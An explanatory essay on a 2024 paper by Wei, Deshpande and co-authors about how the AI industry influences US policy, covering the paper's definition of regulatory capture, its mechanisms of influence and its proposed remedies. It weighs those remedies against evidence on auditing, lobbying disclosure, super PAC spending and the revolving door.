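# The recommendations of Chinmay Deshpande and his co-authors for resisting regulatory capture of AI governance

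## The 2024 paper and what it means by regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that results from industry influence on policymakers and goes against the public interest. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms want heavy regulation of their own market because a demanding licence keeps new competitors out. Later scholars broadened the idea to include industry influence that keeps rules weak, and influence on legislatures and courts as well as regulators.

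By 2023 the phrase "regulatory capture" was common in arguments about artificial intelligence, though few people who used it said how capture would happen. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande tried to be more exact by asking experts how the AI industry influences United States policy on general-purpose AI, meaning systems with a wide variety of uses. They also doubted that all talk of capture was sincere, since companies sometimes complain of it when doing so suits them.

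The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). It came from a technology and security centre at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and was funded by gifts from RAND's supporters. Wei, a RAND fellow, was also at Harvard Law School, and the other three authors were at Harvard University. A longer preprint, posted on 16 October 2024, adds the interview questions, a literature review and a table of possible remedies.

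Deshpande is the paper's fourth author. According to its contribution statement, Wei was the main organiser and writer, Wei and Ezell developed the concepts and collected the data, and Gabrieli and Deshpande helped with data analysis, review and editing. For the analysis, Gabrieli and Deshpande each independently went through the anonymised transcripts and labelled the goals, actors and forms of influence that came up. The paper does not attribute any recommendation to a particular author, so the recommendations belong to all four. Deshpande later worked on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit that works on civil liberties and technology policy, but the paper does not set out the Center's positions.

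### Two conditions, both required

According to Wei and colleagues, capture requires a policy outcome that is against the public interest and that results from industry influence on policymakers. They use three invented cases to show how these two conditions work together.

Suppose AI companies lobby Congress to pay for government testing of AI models. Congress agrees, and the testing makes the public safer. The companies got what they wanted, but this isn't capture, because the outcome is good for the public.

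If a sensible AI bill dies because the legislative session ran out of time, and no company had anything to do with it, the public still loses. But this is an ordinary policy failure, and it isn't regulatory capture either.

In the last case, a developer successfully lobbies for an exemption from a safety rule. It then releases a system that the rule would have stopped, and the system hurts people. This case is capture because industry influence produced the harmful outcome.

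The definition covers both Stigler's version, where incumbents want more regulation, and the opposite case, where companies lobby for less. It excludes failed attempts, so lobbying hard for a bad exemption and losing counts as influence but not capture. Deshpande and his co-authors also insist that some industry participation is desirable, since companies know things about AI systems that regulators need to know.

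The definition is hard to apply. Someone has to decide what the public interest is, and the experts interviewed didn't agree on that. Across 17 interviews, they named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a piece of lobbying and still disagree about whether capture took place. The authors decline to settle which outcomes count. The causal condition is also hard to apply. In the exemption case, an observer would have to show that the lobbying made the difference, but most information about industry influence is not public.

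The 2024 paper sorts the ways a policy outcome can go wrong into three types. The content of a policy can be bad, as when a rule is too weak to protect anyone. Enforcement can be uneven, as when an agency lets certain firms off. The structure of government can also be at fault, as when an agency lacks the money to enforce its own rules. Interviewees talked mostly about content, and more of them feared weak or absent rules than excessive ones. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

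### Fifteen mechanisms in five groups

A mechanism of influence is a channel through which industry can affect policy. In the preprint, Wei and colleagues list 15 of them, in five groups:

- Personal engagement covers advocacy (lobbying, private meetings, public hearings) and procedural obstruction. Example: a company's representative joins a standards committee and keeps stalling the discussion.
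- Incentive shaping covers donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; and the revolving door, which is the movement of staff between government and the industry it regulates. Example: a company hires a legislator's chief of staff.
- Information capture covers agenda-setting, information management and information overload. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems, goals and solutions policymakers consider in the first place. Information management means selectively sharing, withholding or distorting information that policymakers need, and overload means burying them in it. Example: a company briefs an agency on the benefits of its technology and leaves out the risks.
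- Cultural capture works through group identity, relationship networks and the high status of industry figures. Example: a regulator regularly plays golf with trade association executives and gradually comes round to their view of the rules.
- Indirect capture covers academic capture, media capture, public relations and the capture of private regulators, which are non-government bodies that do regulatory work, such as auditors and standards-setting organisations. Example: a company pays for a university laboratory, and the researchers there go on to advise Congress.

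The first four groups act on policymakers directly. Indirect capture needs an extra step, because the researcher, journalist or auditor must in turn influence policy. A corporate grant to a university is therefore not capture by itself, even if it biases the research. Cultural capture is the vaguest group, as Deshpande and his co-authors admit. A company may benefit from existing friendships and admiration without doing anything deliberate.

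The groups also overlap. Some companies help pay for technically trained staff in congressional offices, which Deshpande and his co-authors classify as incentive shaping. But a former congressional staffer told them that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation, which looks more like agenda-setting. Lobbying by trade associations is advocacy, but it can also leave policymakers believing that the whole industry agrees, and one interviewee thought perceived industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence. A remedy aimed at one mechanism may do little to stop the same influence through another.

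### What the interviews can support

Wei conducted 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a fixed set of questions but could follow up freely. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. The paper classifies two interviews as being with people from government, five with academics or researchers, six with US civil society, three with EU civil society and one with a UK think tank.

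Wei and colleagues found their interviewees through employers, published lists of AI policy experts, web searches and personal referrals. They sought a range of backgrounds and political views but did not sample randomly. They contacted nobody who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. This avoided asking companies to judge their own conduct, but it also left out the people who know most about what the companies were trying to do. Both government interviewees came from Congress, one of them a former staffer, and the list of roles includes nobody at a regulatory agency, which seems a real gap in a study of regulatory capture.

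Wei asked each interviewee about the goals of AI regulation and the aims of industry, then showed them a table of mechanisms. He asked which mattered most in AI policy, whether they had seen any in action, what was in place to prevent them, and whether those measures worked. Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, and information management in nine. Status and media capture came up in seven each. Procedural obstruction and information overload came up in one each, and nobody thought companies were using private threats.

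As examples of agenda-setting, interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China, and announcing voluntary commitments that then became the starting point for discussions of law. An AI ethics researcher complained that police and military uses went unexamined because attention was on text and image generation. As an example of information management, one interviewee pointed to OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. On status, an EU think tank employee described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". On the media, companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host events with news outlets, but two interviewees said that outlets can be very hostile to the technology industry.

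Some evidence on advocacy comes from outside the interviews. The authors cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023, though this figure measures effort and gives little indication of results.

The counts need the same caution, because they record how many interviews treated a mechanism as important, not how often companies use it or how much it changes policy. Interviewees were also responding to a list, which Wei revised as the interviews went on. The ranking seems a sound enough picture of what worried people close to AI policy in early 2024, and the authors argue that other interview studies have reached diminishing returns with samples of this size. The ranking is much weaker evidence about which mechanism most needs to be countered.

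The order is slightly different in the literature review. Of the 120 articles that Wei and colleagues kept, 29 touched on private regulator capture, 29 on information management and 27 on agenda-setting. Only one discussed status, which had come up in seven interviews. Most of these articles gave capture a few sentences at most, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading much into the numbers. Still, the gap suggests that people who work around policymakers notice something about prestige that most researchers had not written about.

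### From mechanisms to remedies

In the abstract, Wei and colleagues recommend technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, transparency and ethics requirements, wider civil society access to policy, and procedural safeguards. In the limitations section, however, they call their discussion of solutions "preliminary and intended only to suggest directions for future research". This more tentative description fits the text better. Most remedies get a sentence or two, often with a citation to work on other industries such as finance, and the paper includes no draft rule or cost estimate.

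Some of the proposals are meant to resist capture in general. These include more funding and talent for government and civil society, watchdog bodies, independent review of regulations, and advisory boards or public advocates. Interviewees also supported notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and responds to them before the rule is final. Other proposals answer particular mechanisms, and the preprint sets these out in a table, which reduces to this:

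| Mechanism | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Advocacy; donations, gifts and bribes; public relations; media capture | More transparency requirements; robust civil society institutions |
| Revolving door | Stronger ethics policies, with enforcement; funding and AI training for ethics offices; better pay and conditions for regulators |
| Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | Earlier access to policymaking for groups outside industry; programmes that help consumers take part; reporting and monitoring requirements |
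| Academic capture | Funding independent of industry; more careers outside industry; access to computing power and data |
| Private regulator capture | Funding independent of industry |
| Procedural obstruction | None; more research needed |
| Group identity; relationship networks; status | None; more research needed |
| Private threats | None; the authors consider this less relevant to the United States |

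The table's entry for status is blank, although the abstract lists status among the forms of influence that the recommended changes are supposed to mitigate. In the body of the paper, the authors do mention a few ideas against cultural capture: recruiting policymakers from more varied backgrounds, changing the culture of agencies, and making officials aware of the problem. But many interviewees thought such targeted measures were largely hopeless, and the authors evidently did not think the ideas solid enough to include in the table.

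The same four authors then condensed their advice for policymakers in a RAND research brief, *Managing Industry Influence in U.S. AI Policy*, dated 13 December 2024. Its tone is firmer than the paper's. It has five recommendations for what policymakers "should" do:

1. Put money into strong civil society organisations, for example through funding that is independent of industry.
2. Consider safeguards in the procedures and institutions of government, among them strong ethics rules.
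3. Give government and civil society more technical expertise of their own, for example by competing for skilled staff.
4. Increase transparency about the AI industry's influence activities.
5. Use reporting and monitoring requirements to give regulators a better view of the industry and to verify the information it supplies.

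## Technical expertise, independent funding and auditing

AI companies know far more about their systems than officials do, and officials mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. A company can use this information gap to influence policy without lobbying. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies stay silent about the contents of their training data, say they have no information about how their data suppliers treat workers, and pick out cases of responsible use that make regulation look less necessary. One interviewee, a leader at a US think tank, also worried about companies stonewalling officials' questions.

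Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives a recent example, from September 2026. It cites a report by the New York Times, which had seen company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Officials who have no right to demand such records have to wait for a journalist to obtain them.

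The 2024 paper proposes four remedies for this dependence: technical staff in government, reporting duties, independent resources for researchers, and independent funding for auditors. Most of the evidence on how they work comes from other sources.

### Technical staff in government

Regulators without in-house expertise can fail to enforce existing law, even when no company lobbies for an exemption. Grantmakers at a philanthropic foundation gave Wei and colleagues the example of Facebook, which let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. The grantmakers said technology companies sometimes got away with breaking long-standing rules for ten years because enforcers "didn't understand what was happening" and lacked the capacity to apply those rules online.

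To build capacity, the paper recommends public AI infrastructure and full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and methods of measurement. The infrastructure would presumably include computing power and data that officials and researchers can use without asking a company, but the paper does not describe it. Nor does it put a figure on full funding. Deshpande and his co-authors reason that a government that can run its own tests has less need to take a company's results on trust.

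It matters who pays these experts, because officials still depend on industry for expertise when companies fund the roles. An academic told Deshpande and his co-authors that some government roles have no public funding, and that companies can "fill the gap".

Interviewees had doubts about expertise itself. The former congressional staffer who thought technical staff made offices less likely to pursue the strictest rules also worried that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds". The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The military knows the numbers better and can always produce more, so a critic who argues on those terms feels certain to lose. An expert at a UK think tank added that a technical debate shuts out groups that have a stake in the outcome but no engineers.

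The worry about technical detail seems the more serious of the two. Hiring engineers would narrow the gap, but the companies would still produce most of the data, so expertise does little unless officials can also demand information. The other effect is harder to judge. An office might drop a strict rule because its new engineer has explained that it wouldn't work, which does the public no harm, or it might drop a good rule because the engineer shares the industry's assumptions. Wei and colleagues note that more moderate regulation is sometimes desirable, and the claim about congressional offices rests on one person's experience.

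According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), federal agencies have responded to the White House's July 2025 plan with measures including model evaluations, new standards and grant opportunities. But an agency can publish a standard without having the staff to check companies' claims. This applies especially to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models with developers' cooperation.

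Officials also need time with a model before the public gets it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). Developers can decline to take part. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), said Trump put off signing that draft after industry pushback. If McDonogh is right, industry influence cut the government's testing time by about two thirds. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on whether it left the public worse off, which nobody can yet show.

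Outsiders have had trouble judging the reviews because the administration kept the review framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked the president to publish it.

### Reporting duties and the power to check

A reporting duty requires a company to hand over information that it might prefer to keep private. The benefits that Wei and colleagues expect from such duties depend largely on verification, because an unchecked report is still the company's own account in a standard format.

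California has partly done this through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the idea behind the law. Companies design their own ways of managing risk, since they have most of the relevant expertise, but must disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

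Kevin Wei, who led the 2024 paper, also co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, a rare case of one of the four returning to a remedy in detail. *Trust but Verify* treats SB 53 as a first step. California still has to decide which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi and the co-authors also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems. The former staffer expected companies to win on technical details like these.

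The state and the companies have few experts to recruit from. Since finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic, Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI, and co-author Michael Chen has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. A state that wants its own experts has to compete for them with the companies it oversees. These moves don't suggest that anyone wrote with a future employer in mind.

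The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties of this kind. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and those whose models pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents. The United States has no comparable federal law. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, with Trump opposed to legislation.

### Money, data and computing power for researchers

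Officials who distrust a company's account can turn to universities and think tanks, but many of these also depend on industry, and not only for money. Research on large models needs computing power that most universities lack, so academics work with companies that have it. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that this favours research useful to whoever owns the computers over purely exploratory work. Industry can therefore influence research without suppressing findings, because some studies never start.

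Some researchers who study the AI industry critically also have ties to it. An AI ethics researcher recalled talking with a group of people who were all very critical of corporate influence at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a large share had.

Among the paper's remedies for academic capture, access to computing power and data seems especially useful alongside independent funding, since a grant does little for a researcher who lacks the computing power or data to run the experiment. Deshpande and his co-authors don't say who should pay for either remedy.

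The former congressional staffer raised a subtler problem, saying that companies often support people who already sincerely agree with them, so there is no need to pay anyone to change their mind. Even if each of these researchers is honest, policymakers will hear more from one side. Conflict-of-interest rules would do little to prevent this. The remedy would have to be enough independent funding for people with other views to stay in the field.

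Funders outside industry have biases too. Foundations have their own priorities, and governments may be reluctant to pay for criticism of their policies. Deshpande and his co-authors acknowledge that other special interests can influence policy in ways distinct from industry, but they leave those out of their study. A mixture of funders is probably safer than any single one.

### Who pays the auditor

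An AI auditor examines a company's systems or practices and reports whether they meet a standard. Wei and colleagues point out that auditors may lack independence or have incentives that distort their results. One interviewee noticed auditors speaking at the same events as the companies and expected this to have some indirect influence.

Deshpande and his co-authors describe the problem in much more detail than their proposed remedy. They suggest in half a sentence that independent funding could reduce industry control over private regulators such as auditors, but they don't discuss who would collect the money, choose the auditor or receive the audit report.

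Deshpande contributed to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a longer treatment of the subject from the Center for Democracy and Technology. The report sorts assessments by how independent they are. At the low end, a company assesses itself, with full access to its own systems. In the middle, a credible outsider who is reasonably disinterested in the result verifies particular claims. At the high end, impartial investigators decide what to examine and how to describe their findings.

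An audit's place on this scale depends on whether the company controls which systems the auditor sees, which questions the auditor may ask, and whether the findings are published. An auditor with no financial tie to the company can therefore still rank low on independence. Bogen sees value in less independent audits too, because insiders have access that outsiders lack, and recommends that internal and external assessors share findings with each other. Bogen also recommends ways of paying assessors that support more independent work, similar to a proposal in the 2024 paper.

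The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors with a reputation for leniency got more business.

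Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Gujarat already had safeguards that seemed strong. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports.

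The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system and left the others in the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool that the researchers had raised |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on accuracy | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |

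In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system made such false readings 80% less likely. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors.

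The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the normal spread between readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% cut in emissions. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, Gujarat changed its rules in January 2015 so that auditors are randomly assigned and their work is double-checked.

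This is strong evidence from a real regulatory system that auditors' incentives matter. It does not show that independent funding is enough, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the common pool, random assignment and repeat measurements. They thought each part depended on the others, since without checks, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor paid by someone else.

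AI would also be harder to audit than pollution, which has units and a legal limit, and which a second team can measure at the same chimney a few days later. It is much less clear what counts as a company's safety controls "working", so Bogen asks evaluators to say before a test what result would cause concern. Random assignment also needs a good supply of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while *Trust but Verify* still lists building up AI evaluation among California's tasks. The central fund that pays the auditors would also need a permanent source of money, either a levy on companies or taxes.

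### The White House accord

Auditing is now part of federal AI policy, though it is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee all this.

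In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

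The companies hire these auditors, which on an ordinary reading means that each company chooses and pays its own. The announced terms include no common pool to pay the auditors and no outside body to choose them. In this respect the accord resembles Gujarat's old system.

The accord is also weaker than Gujarat's old system because its auditors, as Mascellino describes it, report to a committee of the company's own board. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball found no announced means of enforcement, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

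Trump's own explanation to reporters was that it is very hard for someone to come and get into these models because they are "very complex". Wei and colleagues would presumably see that complexity as a reason to build expertise in government.

Companies seem free to hire lenient auditors under the accord, but the audits could still be useful. An audit would rate well on Bogen's scale if the company picked a demanding auditor, gave it wide access and published the results. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

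Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers and is funded largely by their fees. If AI companies funded a shared body this way, no single company could easily dismiss a tester for giving it a bad report, but the industry would still be paying for its own supervision.

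## Lobbying disclosure, conflict-of-interest rules and public participation

Lobbyists will still visit officials who have good engineers and honest audits, and those officials may later want jobs at the companies the lobbyists represent. Wei and colleagues therefore also propose making industry's contacts with officials public, tightening the rules for people who move between government and industry, and involving other groups in policymaking earlier.

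### What lobbyists disclose

Much lobbying happens through ordinary social contact. Interviewees described private meetings, panels and salon dinners, and one said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. A think tank executive had been to dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". Deshpande and his co-authors suggest that companies and officials would be more accountable if they had to disclose such events and what they cost. An employee of an EU think tank suggested also requiring disclosure of lobbyists' meetings with policymakers, but expected this to help only slightly.

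The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 already requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports on their lobbying and half-yearly reports on political contributions (Government Accountability Office, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, 2026). The quarterly reports name the chamber or agency that a lobbyist contacted, but not the particular official or the date. A register of meetings would add these details. The European Commission has one for its senior members, and an interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the AI industry. The US quarterly reports don't contain enough detail to calculate an equivalent figure for Congress.

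The reports do show the scale of lobbying. *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), searched them for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. It found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022. Clients often share lobbyists, so the study also counted each pairing of lobbyist and client as a separate hiring. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 hirings, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

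These figures are a poor measure of effort, since a lobbyist who raised AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. They also don't show whether industry's share has changed since 2023, because the 85% cited in the 2024 paper comes from an earlier Public Citizen count that used a different method and left out data centres.

The count also misses a good deal of lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company lobbying about data centres may write only "energy infrastructure" on the form. According to guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt from registering if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an individual is exempt if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their working time for a client. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure*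 (2026) lists other activities that largely go unreported, including public relations, paid grassroots campaigns and strategic advice from former lawmakers.

One interviewee, an expert at a US think tank, was more positive about transparency than most and described the Lobbying Disclosure Act and the Foreign Agents Registration Act as effective and strictly enforced. The latter covers people who do political work for foreign governments and other foreign interests. The enforcement record is more mixed. For filing years 2016 to 2025, GAO counted 12,391 referrals of lobbyists to federal prosecutors for missing reports. By December 2025, prosecutors had closed about 46% of them because the lobbyists had since filed. Prosecutors often enforce the lobbying law by email or phone, although compliance has improved in recent years. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring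 criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

Even perfect compliance with disclosure rules would not correct the imbalance between corporate and other lobbying. A legislator who learns that corporations account for four fifths of AI lobbying hirings still has to find someone to argue the other side, so the usefulness of disclosure probably depends on well-funded civil society groups.

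### Election money in 2026

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Only four interviewees at the time considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence, and a fifth expected them to become one.

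By 2026 the sums were much larger. A super PAC is a political committee that may accept unlimited donations to spend on elections if it acts independently of candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that one super PAC, Leading the Future, received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

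Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be another organisation. Public First Action, the non-profit behind the rival network, doesn't have to disclose who funds it. It passed about $24 million to three super PACs, whose filings list the non-profit as the source. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million. At least $60 million had therefore come from other donors.

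Anthropic (2026) has published its own donations, which reached $40 million in July, and says the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election. But a restricted gift can still free other money for campaigning. Leading the Future's network has its own non-profit, Build American AI, which promotes data centres. Ecarma (2026) reports in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* that the non-profit does not have to report its donors either, and says it holds $50 million.

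In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs in the Leading the Future network. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), it says they paid shell companies to conceal which firms did the work. According to Birnbaum's summary of the complaint in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), more than 90% of their spending went through newly formed Delaware companies. The super PACs deny wrongdoing.

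Many of the more than 300 online video campaigns that Koltai analysed didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement in Utah praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs on the other side also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Voters can't learn from such advertisements which AI policy is at stake, even if they look up the sponsor.

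The results show why spending is a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. The most the industry spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in November.

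Disclosure may have helped make AI money a political liability, since reporters could trace Leading the Future's funds to a few named investors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Nobody has separated the effect of disclosure from the effect of anger about data centres and jobs.

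A donor can also have influence without winning elections. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them. If a legislator drops an AI bill to avoid hostile advertising, that decision does not appear in any filing.

Stronger limits would face constitutional obstacles. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center calls for fuller disclosure and better enforcement of the rule that super PACs stay independent of candidates. But it says neither is enough while corporations may spend without limit, a right that rests on the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. Deshpande and his co-authors likewise warn that targeted measures against donations and advocacy may face legal barriers.

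### Jobs on both sides

The revolving door can affect policy before anyone changes jobs, because an official may treat a possible future employer leniently. After the move, the company has an employee who has contacts in government and knows how decisions are made there.

Two interviewees independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, O lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from regulatory requirements. Another interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Neither case proves that the job change altered policy.

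Experts disagreed about how much companies' hiring of former officials mattered in early 2024. Two didn't see it as a major problem, but others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. Something similar has already happened in energy regulation. Tanglis and O'Grady describe former members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission who now have ties to companies connected with data centres. A former chairman's consulting firm represents a data centre trade group in the rule-making discussions of PJM, which runs a wholesale electricity market serving at least part of 13 states. This kind of work doesn't appear in lobbying data.

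Wei and colleagues cite better evidence from a 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, who compared US patent examiners' decisions with their later careers. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The resulting patents attracted fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. This supports the worry that officials favour future employers, but researchers could detect the pattern because patent examiners make many similar decisions. An AI agency would make far fewer, so a favour to one company would be much harder to detect.

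The 2024 paper's main remedy is stricter, properly enforced limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government. A typical limit is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not lobby their old colleagues. By the time it ends, their contacts and inside knowledge are worth less to an employer. Congress lengthened its own cooling-off period in 2007 after a lobbying scandal. But such a ban doesn't necessarily stop a former official from advising a company's lobbyists behind the scenes. GAO has also estimated that 21% of quarterly lobbying reports included lobbyists who had not properly disclosed their past government jobs.

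Ethics offices also need to understand the industry. An academic told Deshpande and his co-authors that conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older fields, because reviewers don't know the companies or the range of jobs in them. A reviewer might not realise, for example, that a cloud computing firm also has a large stake in an AI developer. Deshpande and his co-authors propose giving these offices more money and training specific to AI.

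Federal law already bars officials, including those arriving from industry, from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The Biden administration also had its appointees pledge to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years. Trump revoked that pledge on his first day back in office in January 2025, without issuing one of his own.

Deshpande and his co-authors acknowledge that tighter rules have a drawback. Government needs to know what is happening in the industry and to employ first-rate technical people, many of whom work for AI companies. A long ban on returning to those companies would deter some of them from public service. The former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress both useful information and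 points that suited the company, and it would have been hard to get one without the other.

Better salaries, working conditions and training would give regulators less reason to leave, without banning them from industry jobs, though government is unlikely to match what AI companies pay. Agencies could also restrict what officials work on, so that an engineer from OpenAI could join an agency but not handle decisions about OpenAI. This would probably lose less expertise than banning moves between industry and government. It would work less well in a field with a handful of leading companies, where an official's former employer may be involved in most of the agency's work.

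### Participation before and after the draft

A policy executive at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that "the very early stage", before anyone has drafted a proposal, is potentially the most important, and that powerful companies could be more involved in it than others. Whoever takes part at that stage helps decide what problem the law addresses. If companies have persuaded officials to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves, groups that arrive later can argue about which uses to include, but will find it difficult to get officials to reconsider that choice.

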